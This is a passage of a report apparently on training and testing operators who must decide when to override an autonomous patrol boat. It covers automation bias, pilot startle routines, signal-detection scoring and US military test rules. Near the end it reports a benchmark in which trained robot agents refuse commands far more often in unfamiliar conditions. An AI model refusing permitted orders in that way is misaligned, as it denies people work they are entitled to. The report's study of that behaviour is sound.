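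*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey proposed their attention model, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in novices or in experts. Manzey had worked on the student experiments, so he knew about the improvement in the table. The review's conclusions are mostly consistent with those experiments. The warning, which was a form of instruction, failed. Exposure to failures greatly reduced one kind of error but did not guarantee that any student would avoid it, and three-quarters of the students still followed bad advice.

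Training could also expose operators to too many failures. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that its failures changed their later behaviour more than its successes did. A trainee who sees a boat fail repeatedly may therefore give too little weight to the times it works.

### Pausing before acting

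Many airlines also teach pilots a short routine for the first moments after a shock. They calm themselves, look at the instruments, and only then decide what to do. Regulators have made training on startle and surprise mandatory, although Annemarie Landman's doctoral thesis *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* points out that there was not enough evidence on how best to teach it.

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed one such routine, "relax, observe, confirm", and tried it on 40 pilots. According to NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), pilots who used it collected information better after an unexpected event. A classroom lesson worked better when combined with coaching in the simulator, but the pilots would have needed more repetition to keep the benefit. Teaching by video seems to be less effective still. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle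 and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019), 38 airline pilots were taught a routine by recorded video, and only seven used it in the scenario that followed.

A routine can also interfere with an operator's response. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL ("calm down, observe, outline, lead"). Pilots who had learned it made better decisions than the others but had worse immediate responses, and some used it at the wrong moment. Its successor, ABC ("aviate, breathe, check"), is shorter and puts flying the aircraft first. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* describes a test with 25 pilots, 13 of whom learned ABC. Learning it had no significant effect on their flying, stress or mental effort, but they used it after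 sudden upsets more often than pilots in the earlier test had used COOL. A test this small could miss a modest benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

Pilots like these routines more than the simulator results would suggest. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024), interviewed ten pilots at a European airline that teaches a five-step "reset":

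1. Announce the reset.
2. Press back into the seat, to avoid fixing on one instrument.
3. Breathe in from the abdomen and out slowly.
4. Tense and relax the shoulders and arms.
5. Check how the other pilot is doing.

Afterwards, the crew rebuild their picture of the situation by calling out everything they observe before drawing any conclusion. All ten pilots spoke well of the method, and one crew noticed a warning light they had missed. The pilots valued checking on their colleague most and mostly skipped the muscle exercise. However, seven of the ten were instructors, and they were recalling events from some time ago. Several described being badly affected by a surprise, but then said they had not needed the reset because they had not really been surprised.

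The pilots' main difficulty was an urge to act at once. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox: the more stress a pilot is under, the more the pause would help and the harder it is to take. In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* (2025), a survey of 234 helicopter pilots by Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues, 90% were open to using ABC, but the most common worry was that there would be no time for it. Only 38% had received any training for startle and surprise, and 1% had learned a breathing technique, compared with 23% of the aeroplane pilots in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*. For upsets, Halldale's *First Look* suggests a sensible compromise in which the pilot takes the urgent action first and does the reset before the next decision.

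The calming steps may matter less on shore than in a cockpit. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) gave 26 pilots eight simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike, a blank display and cargo breaking loose. During each event, the pilots also heard a string of numbers and had to click once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots clicked more slowly the more startled they were, but surprise had no significant effect. The effect of startle disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared scenarios, because other differences between them, such as workload, mattered more.

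Surprise can still do harm despite that result. Sorting numbers measures how fast someone can think, not whether they understand why the aircraft is misbehaving, and surprised pilots in Landman's 2017 stall experiment started a familiar recovery incorrectly. But an operator at a desk hears no bang and feels no drop, so they are more likely to be puzzled than frightened, and the pilots in the interviews doubted that the reset helped much with automation surprises. For the patrol boat's operator, the useful part is probably the rule about naming observations before causes.

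How much a pause matters also depends on what the boat is doing. The helicopter survey assumed that ABC takes ten seconds. If the boat has stopped in slack water, a ten-second pause does almost no harm. If it has swung off course at 4 metres a second, it will travel 40 metres in that time, so the operator should order it to hold before doing anything else.

### Practice with a machine that is right

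Nearly all of these experiments trained people on equipment that fails. Operators also have to recognise when a machine is right to refuse, and failing to do so can be fatal. Before Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, its pilots pulled back on the controls during a stall and overrode an automatic safety system, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*.

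The one partial exception is Pritchett and Fleming's programme for airline pilots, which improved compliance with collision-avoidance commands. But pilots can learn a general rule to obey these commands, because the commands are nearly always worth obeying. The patrol boat is wrong in 72% of its stops, so its operator needs to tell correct stops from mistaken ones.

A training session could mix the two. Bahner and colleagues fitted 14 faults into 100 minutes, and a boat operator could face 14 departures in the same time. At the boat's usual error rates, about four of them should be warranted. The session should also include a couple of hazards that the boat fails to notice. These are some of the events it might contain:

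| What the trainee sees | Evidence within reach | Was the boat right? | Good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a routine patrol, the boat stops and reports an obstacle | A nearby vessel's accurate sonar also finds one | Yes | Defer |
| The same screen | The other vessel's sonar finds nothing | No | Check, then override |
| The same screen | No other vessel is in range | No | Defer |
| The boat stops repeatedly in open water | The mode display reads "survey" | No | Change the mode |
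| The boat turns for home in mid-task | The log shows a short loss of the radio link | No | Send it back to the task |
| The boat carries on and reports nothing | The camera shows a rower ahead | No, it missed the hazard | Stop it |

After each event, the instructor freezes the simulation. The trainee names the likely cause, the evidence for it and how sure they are, and only then learns whether the departure was warranted. The instructor separately judges whether the decision fitted the evidence. For example, the trainee in the third row was right to defer even though there was nothing in the water.

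Trainers must keep those two judgements apart. Trainees who hear only whether the boat was right will hear "no" after ten of the 14 departures, and are likely to learn to override it. Suppose that all 14 happened on routine patrols, where a needless delay counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 20, and that there was no way to check. Overriding every time would cause four collisions, for a loss of 80, while deferring every time would cause ten delays, for a loss of 10. Showing trainees these totals at the end would probably correct the impression better than a lecture.

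No one has tested this session as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Part of the session | Evidence for it | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, varied events | Nine of ten pilots landed, against two of ten | That it works for judging a machine as well as for flying one |
| Every type of error that the boat makes | Bahner and colleagues found that exposure helps only with the type of error people have seen | That operators will react as students did |
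| Coaching in a simulator, not only a lesson | NLR found the combination more effective | That it applies outside startle training |
| Warranted refusals | Training improved compliance with collision-avoidance commands | Nearly everything, since those pilots did not have to judge which commands were right |
| A realistic share of warranted refusals | Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures have the stronger effect on behaviour | That this ratio is the best one for learning |
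| Feedback after every decision | The students had feedback after each 20-minute practice unit | That more frequent feedback helps, and that trainees can keep the two judgements apart |

The realistic ratio gives a trainee only four examples from which to learn what a correct refusal looks like. An instructor could start with equal numbers of correct and incorrect refusals, tell the trainee that the mix is artificial, and move to the realistic ratio later.

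### Who does what

When a boat departs from its orders, the crew has to announce it, keep control and find the cause, but crews do not always decide beforehand who will do each task. Participants in a discussion recorded in NASA's *Training for Emergencies* observed that airline procedures did not specify who should fly and who should run the checklist in an emergency. Captains decided for themselves, and practice varied between airlines. On Air France 447, control passed between the two co-pilots without a clear handover while the aircraft was falling.

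A control station with two people could use a procedure like this:

1. Whoever notices first calls it in a fixed phrase, such as "Departure, boat two, stopped", without waiting to be sure.
2. The operator replies "I have control", makes the boat safe if it is still moving, and remains the only person who sends it orders.
3. The second person reads out the mode, the state of the radio link and any independent sensor, then says how much time is left.
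4. Each of them names a likely cause. If they disagree and there is time, they hold the boat and check.
5. The operator announces the decision and the reason for it.

The time check comes from Gillen's study of startle training, as described by the Flight Safety Foundation. The crews who did well in a high-altitude scenario were those who identified the problem correctly, while at low altitude, managing time was an important predictor of success. A crew that knows whether it has eight seconds or three minutes can tell which situation it is in.

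The readings come before the theories because two people can easily share one mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals, and a second person who has just heard the operator say "false echo" is likely to look for one. The interviewed pilots valued checking on a colleague for a related reason. One said that without that check, the two pilots would have kept working separately, because the other was still absorbed in what had happened.

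When several boats are at sea, a third person should ignore the departure and keep watching everything else. The VICAR 602 hit a rowing scull when two distracted people were doing a job meant for three. An operator working alone has to make the boat safe first and look for the cause afterwards. Researchers have not tested any of these arrangements with autonomous boats.

### How quickly the skill fades

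Neither the Dutch pilots nor the students took another test weeks or months later, so nobody knows how long their advantage lasted. Research on other skills suggests that judgement fades faster than handling. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skills people had stopped using and found large losses after a year, greater for mental tasks than physical ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) found the same pattern in 747 pilots. They could still steer and scan their instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, and those who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse.

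Ordinary work would give the patrol-boat operator plenty of practice with false alarms but almost none with silent misses. Suppose the operator supervises 45 passages through the channel each month. At the error rates used earlier, the boat would stop about three times a month, but a stop would be warranted less than once a month, and the boat would miss a real obstacle about once in two years. Short, unannounced simulator events between missions could supply the rare cases, though how often to run them is a guess until someone measures how quickly the skill fades.

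Armed forces publish little about how they train operators for a machine that refuses an order. Military training in general does not seem to make surprises easier to bear. In the helicopter survey, the 115 pilots with a military background reported as much stress and mental effort during surprises as the 119 civilians did. Finding time to practice is also a problem. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office examined seven Air Force drone units and found that, on average, only 35% of their pilots had completed the training for all their required missions, partly because some units were short of pilots. The mixed session would take nearly two and a half hours per operator with three minutes of feedback on each of the 14 departures.

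## How can the balance be tested before a mission?

An operator who has finished the mixed session may still override too readily or too rarely, and a navy needs to find out before it hands over a boat. Counting overrides is not enough. Suppose two operators each face 20 unwarranted and 20 warranted departures. One overrides every unwarranted departure and no others, while the other decides by coin toss and also overrides 20. Both have an override rate of 50%. A test made up only of unwarranted departures is no better, because someone who overrides everything without looking will pass it.

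### Sorting the decisions

A useful test needs both kinds of departure, and testers who know which is which. Each decision then falls into one of four boxes.

| | Operator overrides | Operator defers |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted departure | Correct override | Wrong deference |
| Warranted departure | Wrong override | Correct deference |

The testers cause the departures deliberately. In a simulator, they can add a false echo to the sonar data or put a net across the channel. At sea, they can sink a real net or make the software report a contact that isn't there, with a safety officer nearby who can stop the boat through a separate control. The operators agree beforehand that they may be surprised, but aren't told when or how. Some sessions should contain no departures, so that operators don't learn to expect one every time.

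The operator has to have access to evidence that differs between warranted and unwarranted departures. If a warranted stop and an unwarranted one look the same on every display, testers can't learn anything about the operator from a poor score. Testers should also include a few hazards that the boat fails to notice, but count them separately, since the boat has not departed from its orders and the table has no row for them.

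### Equal skill, opposite leanings

Operators A and B take a test with 20 departures of each kind.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted departures overridden | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Warranted departures overridden | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bias ($c$) | −0.5 | +0.8 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell two kinds of event apart and how readily they act. The theory assumes that each departure leaves the operator with some level of suspicion that the boat is wrong. Suspicion follows overlapping bell curves of the same width for warranted and unwarranted departures, with a higher average for unwarranted ones. The operator overrides the boat whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold.

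*Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. An operator with a $d'$ of zero is guessing. *Bias*, $c$, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the operator's threshold. A negative $c$ is a leaning towards overriding, and a positive one is a leaning towards deferring. If $H$ is the share of unwarranted departures that the operator overrides and $F$ is the share of warranted ones, then

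$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For operator A, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.4)$ is −0.25, so $d'$ is 1.53 and $c$ is −0.51. For operator B, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.64, which makes $d'$ 1.64 and $c$ +0.82.

The formulas fail if a share is 0 or 1, because $z$ becomes infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With that correction, the operators' sensitivities are 1.4 and 1.5. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative, $A'$, which does not assume bell curves. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Operator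 A scores 0.85 and operator B scores 0.84.

Forty departures are enough to show that the two lean in opposite directions, but far too few to rank their skill. Each $d'$ has a margin of error of about ±1, so the gap of 0.1 is not evidence that one is more skilled than the other. Halving that margin would take four times as many departures.

A tester who counted only correct decisions would see no difference between the two operators. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of the same mistake in comparing decision aids, because an aid can change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that accuracy can improve either because the overseer has become better at telling sound advice from flawed advice or because the overseer has become more suspicious. A designer who cannot tell which happened might make the wrong change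 next.

### Which leaning is better?

The test alone can't show which leaning is better, because that depends on the losses used to set the override threshold and on how often the boat is right. About 28 in 100 of the patrol boat's real stops are warranted. If both operators kept their habits from the test, then with the earlier values for a collision and a delay, their expected losses over 100 stops would be as follows.

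| | Operator A | Operator B | Always defer | Always override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol | 231 | 64 | 72 | 560 |
| Urgent delivery | 155 | 721 | 1,440 | 28 |

On routine patrols, operator B does much better than A, but only slightly better than a standing order to accept every stop. On urgent deliveries, A does better than B, and a standing order to override every stop would do better than either. The commander should probably give that override order before the boat leaves, unless there is a side channel or someone may be in the water. When the two kinds of error are closer to equally bad, A's leaning is better if a wrong override is less than about three times as bad as a wrong deference, and B's is better above that ratio.

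The best bias for a given operator follows from the same quantities. If $p$ is the share of departures that are warranted, and $L_o$ and $L_d$ are the losses from wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring, then

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{p\,L_o}{(1-p)\,L_d}.$$

For operator B on routine patrols, this gives about +1.25. Moving from +0.8 to that value would cut the loss only from 64 to 59. Better information would help more. An operator who always followed the more accurate of the two neighbouring sonars considered earlier would have a $d'$ of 2.9 and a loss of 35.

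If sensitivity is low, the first step is therefore to give the operator better information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, and lists hidden, delayed and scattered cues among the things that make it harder, along with poor attention, motivation and training. The display is therefore not always the cause. Testers can look for the cause by replaying similar departures with all the evidence on one page and no time limit. If $d'$ rises, the operator could use the evidence but could not find it in time. If it stays low, either the operator needs practice in interpreting the evidence or the sensors can't separate the two cases.

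An operator with the wrong bias needs training or clearer priorities. Operator A may not know that a collision on a routine patrol is 20 times as bad as a delay. If so, one sentence in the briefing might be enough. If A knows this and still overrides 40% of warranted stops, showing A the total losses from the test would be a sensible next step.

The test can shift the bias. Half of its stops are warranted, compared with 28% at sea, and operators who notice this may defer more than they would on a mission. Using the real proportion would avoid the problem, but a test with 20 warranted stops would need about 51 unwarranted ones. At the training session's pace, it would last eight and a half hours, rather than almost five for the balanced version. Testers could use the balanced version to measure sensitivity and a shorter session with the real proportion to check the bias.

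### Ratios, reaction times and questionnaires

Researchers who study AI advice call the two errors over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how such reliance is measured. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that studies present the two separately, add them together, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions. Adding them would give operator A 10 errors and operator B 11, which hides the important difference in the kind of errors they make.

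Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that keeps it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies them to cases in which a person first gives an answer, then sees that the machine disagrees, and then decides again:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the machine's correct answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the machine was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept their own correct answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the machine was wrong}}$$

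The first ratio measures justified reliance on the machine, and the second measures justified reliance on oneself. If both operators wanted to continue through the channel every time, operator A would score 0.60 and 0.90, and operator B would score 0.95 and 0.50. These scores are the shares of correct decisions in the two rows of the four-box table, so in this case the ratios add no information, but they are easier to explain to a commander than $d'$.

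The ratios require the operator's first opinion. When the boat refuses, that opinion is clear because the operator has just ordered it to go on. Before a deviation, the operator may have no opinion about the side channel, and asking for one would reveal that the boat might turn into it.

Time to intervene matters because the boat keeps moving while the operator decides. But a quick intervention is only good if intervening was right, and an operator who correctly defers has no intervention time to record. A single total also combines the time to notice the departure, the time to decide and the time for the command to take effect. Recording these separately would show whether to improve the alert, the explanation or the radio link. The most useful summary for a commander may be the share of dangerous departures that operators stopped in time.

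Trust questionnaires are quick and cheap, but nobody can tell whether a rating is too high or too low without comparing it with the boat's reliability. Operators A and B could both give the boat 4 out of 7 and treat its stops in opposite ways, because the rating describes the boat in general, while each decision concerns one stop with its own evidence and deadline. Actions also depend on what else a person can do. Some of the maze players kept following a robot they no longer trusted, and the Navy volunteers who preferred a robot that refused never had to decide whether to override it. Questionnaires are worth giving after the test, since an operator's reasons may explain a strange pattern of decisions.

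### A clean record can mislead

If an operator faces 30 warranted departures and overrides none, the trials rule out wrong-override rates above roughly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but they don't rule out lower rates. An operator with a true rate of 10% would still have a $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, chance of a clean record. On routine patrols, a 10% rate would add 56 to the loss over 100 stops, which is most of what always deferring would lose. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 clean trials.

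Pooling trials from several operators is the obvious way to reach such numbers, but the result is an average for the group. If ten operators each completed 30 trials without error, that would be good evidence that their average error rate is low, though one of them might still be much worse than the rest.

More trials also make the departures less surprising. Most of the engineering students who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault that their aid missed, but few overlooked the second, so averaging the two results would hide the difference. An operator at sea who meets the first false echo in a month will be more surprised than one in a test who has already met a dozen that morning.

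Testers should therefore analyse the first departure each operator sees separately from the later ones. Each operator has only one first departure, so the test needs many operators. Half should see a warranted departure first and half an unwarranted one. Testers can use the later departures to measure sensitivity and bias. They should either keep crews who have finished apart from those still waiting or change the scenarios between crews.

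IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, notes that an autonomous system can encounter too many situations to test them all, and that the number grows even faster when the system shares decisions with people. Testers should therefore choose departures that differ in ways likely to matter, such as the sensor involved, the mode and the time available, instead of repeating one false echo 30 times.

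### From questionnaire to open water

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Whether operators know the rules, and how they judge a refusal when they have time to think | What they will do when surprised |
| Simulator | Sensitivity, bias and timing over many planted departures, including dangerous ones | The effects of fear, real consequences and long quiet watches |
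| Field exercise | Whether the display, radio link and override work together at sea | Precise error rates, since each planted departure ties up boats and crews |
| Operational records | How often departures occur, and what operators do when the outcome matters | Whether many of the departures were warranted, and what happens in rare cases |

Operators may behave differently in a simulator than on a real mission. They may override the system more readily because a simulated collision drowns nobody and delays no ship, or more cautiously because an examiner is watching. Some may not believe in the danger at all, like several of the volunteers in the smoke-filled building. Testers can add tiredness, extra tasks and a result that goes on the operator's record, but these only partly substitute for the pressures of a real mission.

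A field exercise adds some of the danger missing from a simulator, and operators have to use the real, awkward equipment. But testers would learn very little about judgement unless they staged departures, because in 100 ordinary passages through the channel the boat would make only about two warranted stops and five unwarranted ones. It is better to repeat at sea a few of the departures used in the simulator. If operators take twice as long at sea, the simulator's times are too short, and the testers can adjust them.

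Operational records are the only evidence from real missions, but they build up slowly. An operator who supervises 45 passages a month would need almost three years to see 30 warranted stops, and the boat's software would probably change several times before then. The records are also biased, because continuing after an overridden stop usually shows whether anything was there, while nobody may ever find out if the operator accepts the stop and turns back. A unit could send a second vessel to check a random sample of accepted stops, so that its records did not consist mostly of stops that overrides had shown to be mistaken.

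### Testing the machine with simulated people

Testers also need to know how well the machine chooses when to refuse. *When Robots Say No*, a benchmark that Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai published in December 2025, compares software agents on this choice in simulation. An agent receives a series of commands of uncertain risk and can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, and compared them with simple rules.

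| | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 70.2% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Refuses above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.26 |
| Trained agents, familiar conditions | 1.3–1.9% | 14.2–16.9 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Trained agents, unfamiliar conditions | 8.3–11.4% | 25.5–31.2 | 0.46–0.58 |

The unfamiliar conditions combined new types of simulated people with changes such as noisier estimates of risk. Under these conditions, the agents refused far more often and still caused more harm. The safest agent used a mask that blocks it from obeying when the estimated risk is high. Its rate of unsafe compliance was 1.3% in familiar conditions and 8.3% in unfamiliar ones, although the paper's abstract says the method eliminates unsafe compliance.

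Unsafe compliance here means the share of risky commands that the agent obeyed *and* that caused harm. If one in five risky commands causes harm when obeyed, an agent can obey five, on average, for each one counted as unsafe compliance. A navy would also want to know how many risky orders the boat obeyed, because orders that did no harm in the test may do harm on a mission.

The benchmark also scores refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of cases warranting refusal in which the agent refused. The fixed-risk rule and one version of a trained agent both scored 0.75, but the rule refused about 11 times per episode and was justified 91% of the time, while the agent refused about 19 times and was justified 78% of the time. As with operators A and B, the single score hides opposite leanings.

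When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed an agent's options to ask for clarification and propose an alternative, its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46 and its unsafe compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A boat that can only obey or refuse may likewise do both badly.

The trust figures are much weaker evidence. Simulated trust falls slightly at each step, rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal, and drops after a safety violation. The formula has no penalty for a needless refusal. The sizes of these changes come from the paper's survey, in which 54 people with an average age of 22 rated written scenarios. All ten scenarios involved a clearly risky request, so nobody rated a mistaken refusal, the kind the patrol boat's operator will see most often.

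The benchmark's target for balanced trust, about 0.70, has a similar problem. It is the average of participants' ratings of a particular mix of obedient and refusing robots, so it doesn't measure how much trust a robot deserves. The trained agents exceeded the target in familiar conditions and fell below it in unfamiliar ones. The simulated person never takes over from the robot, so the benchmark can't be used to study overrides. The benchmark is an inexpensive way to discard bad refusal policies before real operators encounter them. CNAS (2025) cautions that even technical measures of the machine alone may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

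### What US military guidance requires

American testers carry out *developmental testing* while engineers are still building a system, and *operational testing* to examine how it performs with its intended users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the main rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits, and how well they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour to prevent unintended results.

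That last requirement comes close to the test described here, but it seems to be worded as if unexpected behaviour should be prevented. On that reading, Operator A would look excellent for overriding 18 of 20 unwarranted departures, because nobody would have to count the eight warranted ones that A also overrode. The manual does not specify how many departures to plant, what mix of warranted and unwarranted ones to use, or what the pass mark for teaming should be. A requirement to test both kinds of departure would suit nearly all systems, even though few would suit a single pass mark.

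The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that declines a planning request or a boat trained to steer by trial and error. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Pentagon (which now uses the name Department of War), showed no change to the manual as of July 2026.

Guidance for the developmental stage is more detailed but not binding. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical to avoiding costly rework. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for more than questionnaires and notes that reaction time and accuracy may also be too crude. For systems with a human on the loop, it recommends testing both whether the system detects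 anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. It describes existing measures of teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature" and warns that they assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress.

Testers can find safety problems before any operator takes part. In one example from the guidebook, a team examined plans for flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the required safety processes. The team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for commands and handovers that would be unsafe in some circumstances even if every component worked. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been unsafe. Testers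 could have reviewed the patrol boat in a similar way to find out what "hold position" does when the navigation is at fault.

Testers may now lack the time and authority to do such work. In January 2026 the Pentagon set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, which probably include parts of the manual. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

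Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to be removed. They worry that operators will either distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and work around it, or defer to it because its recommendations are so fluent. Thirty days would be enough for a first look at which is happening, if somebody had prepared the scenarios in advance. At the pace used earlier, ten operators could each face 30 warranted and 30 unwarranted departures in just over seven hours.
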